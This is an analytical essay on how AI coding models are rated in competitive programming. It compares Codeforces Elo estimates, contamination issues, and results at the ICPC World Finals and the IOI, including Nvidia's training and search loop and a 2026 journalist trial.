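R1 is rated 2,029 on DeepSeek's Div. 2 test, 1,530 on its Div. 1 test and 1,442 on LiveCodeBench Pro. The last two ratings come from very different tests, though they are similar. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues' paper allows a closer comparison because it rates R1 by division. R1's rating there is 1,191 on Div. 2 problems, 838 points below DeepSeek's figure, and 1,319 on Div. 1 problems, 211 points below.

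The number of attempts could account for much of the 838-point gap. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per problem, while LiveCodeBench Pro counted one. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, gained 541 points, from 1,793 to 2,334, when given ten attempts instead of one. Speed could account for another 200 to 300 points if DeepSeek assumed instant answers. Together these effects could add up to 741 to 841 points, which would close the gap only at the top of that range.

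But the two effects may not be the full explanation. Alibaba gave Gemini 2.5 Pro eight attempts, assumed instant answers, and calculated a rating of 2,001. That is only nine points above Gemini's rating in the LiveCodeBench Pro paper, or 226 above the one Google listed later. If the more generous rules helped R1 much more than Gemini, something else was probably involved, such as easier contests or test cases that let wrong programs through.

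The 499-point gap between DeepSeek's own two ratings needs a different explanation, because both tests used 16 answers and the harder one allowed longer reasoning. Harder problems alone don't explain it, since R1 did slightly better on Div. 1 than on Div. 2 in LiveCodeBench Pro. Failing a hard problem there barely lowers a model's rating, because a model rated 1,442 has only a 0.2% chance of solving a problem rated 2,500. But in contest standings, a model that solves nothing in Div. 1 finishes behind nearly everyone in a strong field, and one such result can pull down the average of many contests. If DeepSeek used the standings, as most laboratories do, a few such contests could explain the low Div. 1 rating.

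### How far the settings move a rating

*When Elo Lies*, published in February 2026 by a team led from Huawei's Canadian research centre, measured such effects directly. Zheng, Dong and colleagues collected 37 contests from February to September 2025. They tested DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini on eight of them, two from each division.

The choice of division had the largest effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2,070 in Div. 2 and 948 in Div. 4, a difference of 1,122 points. This is strange because Div. 4 contests are the easiest. LiveCodeBench Pro found the opposite pattern, with most models earning their highest ratings in Div. 3 and Div. 4.

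An upper limit in the calculation explains part of this. MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 both averaged exactly 1,500.5 in Div. 4, which suggests that a model's rating cannot rise much above those of the humans in the contest. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* shows the same pattern, listing a rating of 2,198 for both second place in one Div. 2 contest and first place in the next, but 3,830 for fourth place in a combined round. Of Nvidia's 40 contests, 29 were Div. 2 or educational rounds, where its model never got more than 2,260. Averaging over such contests makes strong models look closer together than they are.

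The limit does not explain DeepSeek v3.1's 948, since two other models reached 1,500.5 on the same contests. Either DeepSeek v3.1 failed problems that those two solved, or the tests rejected some of its correct programs.

Repeated runs also gave different results. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 over the eight contests in its first run and 1,483 in its third, a drop of 349 points. Kimi K2's averages stayed within 29 points of each other. The largest change in a single contest was 1,348 points, for DeepSeek v3.1, which solved one problem of a Div. 1 contest in one run and none in another.

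One problem can matter this much because the rating formula is very steep at the bottom of the standings. Suppose a model competes against 1,000 humans, all rated 2,200. If it finishes behind 999 of them, it gets a rating of about 1,000. If it solves one problem in the first minute, it passes everyone who solved nothing and everyone who solved only that problem but took longer. If that leaves 600 people ahead, its rating is about 2,130. In Nvidia's earlier tests, described in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 14-billion-parameter model got a rating above 2,600 in one contest and below 1,000 in a Div. 1 contest where it solved nothing.

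Averaging over more contests reduces such jumps. A change of 1,348 points in one contest moves the mean of eight contests by 169 points and the mean of 54 by 25. But adding contests does not remove the effect of division, because adding more Div. 2 rounds to a test made up entirely of them does not raise its upper limit.

The study's headline figure of 394 points overstates how much the order of submissions matters. It is the largest difference between the best and worst possible orders, and it comes from Qwen3-235B in one Div. 2 contest. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average difference was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. A random order would usually give a result between those of the best and worst orders.

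The study has its own weaknesses. Its maximum figures come from two contests per division, so a single unusual contest can produce them. The paper's contest counts by division add up to 35 instead of 37. The study used tests written by a language model, and it also relied on DeepSeek's R1-0528 to write the programs that check answers to problems with several valid answers. A faulty checker could reject correct programs.

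Zheng, Dong and colleagues also present R1's 1,530 as a downward revision of its 2,029, but the two figures come from different divisions. The difference is therefore better evidence for the study's own finding about divisions than for unexplained instability.

### Contamination

According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek tried to prevent contamination by removing training texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. DeepSeek acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases and that benchmarks published before 2024 may be contaminated. Paraphrases are a particular concern in competitive programming because people explain the solutions to past contests in their own words in many places.

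Newer problems are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. R1's LiveCodeBench problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, after the training data of its base model ended. DeepSeek also tested R1 on recent mathematics contests, where it did about as well as o1. The paper gives no dates for the ten Codeforces contests used to calculate R1's rating of 2,029, so those problems may have been in the training data.

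For models without a published cut-off date for their training data, including R1, LiveCodeBench Pro checked that the model was released before the problems were. R1 could not have trained on those problems, so its rating of 1,442 is free of contamination, while its rating of 2,029 may not be.

DeepSeek-V3's results give some reason to suspect that it had seen the problems in DeepSeek's Codeforces test during training. In that test, V3 was 375 points ahead of GPT-4o and 417 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On LiveCodeBench Pro it was slightly behind both, and on the original LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek's own table put it between them. V3 had a large lead only on the Codeforces test, whose contests are undated. Earlier exposure to the problems would produce this pattern, but so could a choice of contests that favoured V3. LiveCodeBench Pro may also have tested a different version of GPT-4o than DeepSeek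 did.

Falling scores on new contests are also hard to interpret. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's score dropped from above 2,300 to around 1,900 over a series of recent contests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. Models that had memorised older problems would show such a decline, but the paper suggests that organisers may have started to choose problems that are difficult for language models, to discourage cheating.

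When Nvidia published its comparison in March 2026, the LiveCodeBench Pro problems it used were eight to 14 months old, so the newest models could have trained on them. That would have raised their scores, but the open-weight models still solved almost none of the hard problems.

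## Results on the problems of the ICPC World Finals and the IOI

Results from big contests avoid several weaknesses of estimated ratings. The organisers keep the problems secret until the start, so a system that works on them during the event cannot have seen them in training. The official judge decides which programs are correct, and the system has the same time limit as the humans. A run made weeks or months later can still use the official tests, but by then people have published solutions, and the laboratory decides how long its system may take.

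At the ICPC World Finals, teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A team solves a problem only if its program passes every hidden test. Ties go to the team with the smaller penalty, which is the sum of its solving times plus 20 minutes for each wrong submission. Codeforces' Div. 3 rounds use the same formula but add ten minutes instead of 20. The top four teams win gold.

IOI contestants work alone, on three problems in each of two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow or partial solution still earns some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and about the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

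### Gemini at the 2025 World Finals

The 2025 ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September, with 139 teams. An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took part remotely under the organisers' guidance. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model started ten minutes after the human teams and solved eight of the 12 problems within 45 minutes and ten within three hours. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12.

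Gemini was fast compared with the teams on the final scoreboard published by ICPC (2025). St. Petersburg State University, which won, had solved four problems after 45 minutes. It finished with 11, solving the eleventh two minutes before the end. The University of Tokyo came second with ten, in 1,096 minutes plus 20 for one wrong submission. Gemini's total for its ten was 677 minutes, which would have put it second. If Google counted from Gemini's own start, which was ten minutes late, the total would be 777 minutes, still enough for second. St. Petersburg solved both of the problems that Gemini missed.

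St. Petersburg solved every problem except Problem C, which no university team solved. The task was to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings.

Gemini solved it within the first half hour. It gave each reservoir a priority value that sets how much its inflow counts. For fixed priority values, dynamic programming (which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones) finds the setting with the largest weighted inflow. By the minimax theorem, the priority values that minimize this largest weighted inflow lead to the answer to the original problem.

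Suppose two ducts, A and B, feed two reservoirs of equal size. If all the liquid goes through duct A, the first reservoir gets 60 litres a minute and the second gets 20. If it all goes through duct B, they get 10 and 50. An even split gives each reservoir 35 litres a minute, and any other split gives one of them less. Now give the first reservoir the weight w and the second 1 − w. The weighted flow is 60w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 40w for duct A and 10w + 50(1 − w) = 50 − 40w for duct B. The larger of these is smallest at w = 0.375, where both are 35, the same flow each reservoir gets from the even split.

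The largest weighted inflow is a bowl-shaped function of the weights. A ternary search finds the bottom of a bowl by comparing the function's values at two points inside an interval, discarding the end section next to the point with the higher value, and repeating. Gemini nested ternary searches to handle several weights.

This system was very different from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was rated 1,992 on LiveCodeBench Pro with one attempt and no tools. In the contest system, several agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests in terminals, and then improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use only what Lin and Cheng call a "lightweight version" of Deep Think. They do not say how many agents or processors the contest system used. ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but did not examine the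 system. The result is therefore good evidence of what Google could achieve with an unknown amount of computation, but not of what a user of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have achieved.

Baku is still the latest World Finals. ICPC now lists the 2026 finals, in Dubai, for April 2027.

### Open-weight models on the same problems

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved ten of the 12 problems. This version reasons at greater length and had no training aimed at these contests. It made 14 submissions for its ten problems, and the four wrong ones added 80 penalty minutes. DeepSeek ranks it second, so its solving times must have added up to less than 1,036 minutes to beat Tokyo.

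Speciale solved Problem C with its first submission. However, DeepSeek ran the test after the event, and Google had published Gemini's solutions and an outline of its method for Problem C in September. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model can find the idea by itself.

Nvidia also solved ten of the 12 problems afterwards, with the 30-billion-parameter model described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, but ranks the result fourth. The model generated up to 1,000 programs per problem, and two of the problems took more than 100 submissions each. Those wrong submissions alone would add thousands of penalty minutes, placing the run behind every team that solved ten problems but ahead of the teams that solved nine.

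Speciale also scored 492 of 600 on the IOI 2025 problems, which would have placed it tenth. It solved two of the six problems completely. Its long reasoning makes it expensive to run. In DeepSeek's Codeforces test, its rating of 2,701 was about level with Gemini 3 Pro's 2,708, but it used 77,000 tokens per answer while Gemini used 22,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far behind both, at 1,480.

An open-weight model had reached IOI gold two months earlier. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes GenCluster, a method that generates many programs and selects which to submit. GenCluster scored 446.75 on the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* passed that threshold by one point with up to 2,000 programs per subtask, and scored 507.66 with up to 5,000.

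### How Nvidia's model gained its points

All these scores depend on both the model's skill and the amount of search used with it. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They started from Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token.

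Nvidia first collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online platforms. An automated system packaged each problem with its tests and reference solutions. Nvidia kept a problem only if known correct programs passed its tests and known wrong ones failed.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash then wrote 1.2 million worked solutions to these problems, with more for the harder ones, and Nvidia trained its model to imitate them. In some examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved an existing program instead of writing a new one, which prepared Nvidia's model for the later repair loop.

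Reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems followed, using the same group-based method as for DeepSeek-R1. A program received a reward of 1 if it got full marks and 0 otherwise.

| Stage | IOI 2025 points | ICPC 2025, solved | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After imitating worked solutions | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |

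These are averages for a single program per problem. Imitating another laboratory's model produced 150 of the 161 points gained on the IOI at this stage. When Nvidia skipped imitation and applied reinforcement learning to the original model, the IOI score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the maximum after 30 steps. DeepSeek had found something similar with its distilled models in January 2025.

Training alone did not bring the model near a gold medal, which required 73% of the points. Much larger models also fell short on the same test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned 56.8% and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, earned 66.0%.

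Nvidia closed the gap with a loop called GenCorrect, which has up to five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system discards those that don't compile.
2. The system picks ten programs that differ from one another. It repeatedly adds the program c for which the smallest value of 1 − sim(c, z), over all programs z already picked, is largest. Here sim measures how similar two programs are. It then sorts all the programs into groups around these ten and takes the most promising one from each group.
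3. The judge scores the ten programs on every subtask, and the system records the best score so far for each.
4. The model receives those scores and three earlier programs, and writes the next 200.

Five rounds of ten submissions use all 50 that the IOI allows. The average score rose from 361 after the first round to 468 after the fifth, which is above the gold threshold. Writing 200 programs and keeping the best score on each subtask gives almost as much, 461, but would require 200 submissions, so the main benefit of the loop is that it stays within the contest's limit.

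Nvidia also trained a model with 550 billion parameters, using fewer worked solutions and no further reinforcement learning on contest problems. It began the loop at 344 points, slightly behind the small model, but finished at 502. The table compares these results with the others on the IOI 2025 problems.

| System | Reported | Points | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 2025 | 591.23 | |
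| OpenAI's system | 2025 | 533.29 | no |
| Nvidia, 550 billion parameters, with loop | Sep 2026 | 502 | release planned |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Dec 2025 | 492 | yes |
| Nvidia, 30 billion parameters, with loop | Sep 2026 | 468 | release planned |
| GenCluster | Oct 2025 | 446.75 | yes |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, 2,000 programs | Mar 2026 | 439.28 | yes |

None of the later systems reached OpenAI's score, although they had up to a year longer and were run after the event, under easier conditions. Nvidia removed the IOI 2025 problems from its additional training data, but the models it started from could already have been trained on them.

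### Nvidia's run during IOI 2026

The IOI of August 2026, in Tashkent, was a cleaner test. Nvidia ran its larger system during the contest, before the problems became public, under the contestants' time limits, with no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. The system scored 535.4 of 600. Gold required 361.12, and the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) gives the same score for Xu. The system was not an official contestant, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

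Nvidia had made three changes for the occasion. It replaced the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GLM-5.2, which raised the larger model's single-program score on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4%. It also stored the model's parameters with less precision, which lowered the score to 52.8% but made the model 3.7 times as fast. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200. To choose among them, it wrote programs that generate test inputs, and the system ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs before submitting the ten it ranked highest.

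These changes probably mattered less than the basic method. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard loop five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, which includes the live result. The weakest run scored three points less than Xu, so the system would usually, but not always, have beaten the best human.

The result also makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the earlier scores. The 2026 problems were harder for humans, with a gold threshold 77 points lower than in 2025 and a top score 93 points lower. Nvidia's system did better on them than on the 2025 problems, even though it could not have seen them. How it compares with humans depends on the year, since a score of 535 would have been 56 points behind the winner in 2025.

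The resources were unequal even though the time limit was the same. The system used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors and could write up to 1,800 programs per problem. If these were about as long as its answers on IOI 2025, it could generate about 150 million tokens per problem.

Ficek and colleagues call this the first time an AI system has outscored the best human on an IOI problem set. OpenAI had already outscored the best humans at the 2025 ICPC finals and on the Japanese site AtCoder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

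In September 2026 Nvidia planned to release the weights of its IOI 2026 model and the code to run it. It cannot release all of the training problems because other organisations hold the rights to some of them.

### Codeforces rounds

Because AI is barred from live Codeforces rounds, *Solvita* replayed 12 finished rounds with 76 problems in total. Its agent's estimated rating settled above 3,000 with each of three underlying models, which reached only 2,700 to 2,850 on their own. As at the IOI, the procedure around the model improved the results considerably.

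A trial by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan used much newer problems. NetEase's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) reports that its journalists gave three models two problems from a Div. 1 round of 21 November 2026, five days after the contest. On the easier problem, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each wrote a program within ten minutes, and all three programs passed the journalists' tests.

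Only one of the 519 human contestants had solved the harder problem, after almost 110 minutes. It involves a game in which players use their pieces to knock out smaller ones. Gemini produced a program in under 16 minutes and GPT in under 13. Both programs rely on the observation that the player with the largest piece wins. If the players' largest pieces are the same size, the player with more pieces of that size wins, and the program needs to analyze the game further only if those counts are also equal. Game problems had been among the types on which the models did worst in 2025.

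But the trial covered only two problems, and the journalists never submitted the programs to Codeforces. For the harder problem, they checked 10,000 games with at most four pieces per player, plus six large cases for which they had no correct answers. The humans also had seven problems to solve in their two hours. Claude returned no program for the harder problem, only a command that would have tested its conjecture by brute force. The journalists had switched off its tools for that run, while Gemini could write files and run programs, so the trial doesn't show which model is better.
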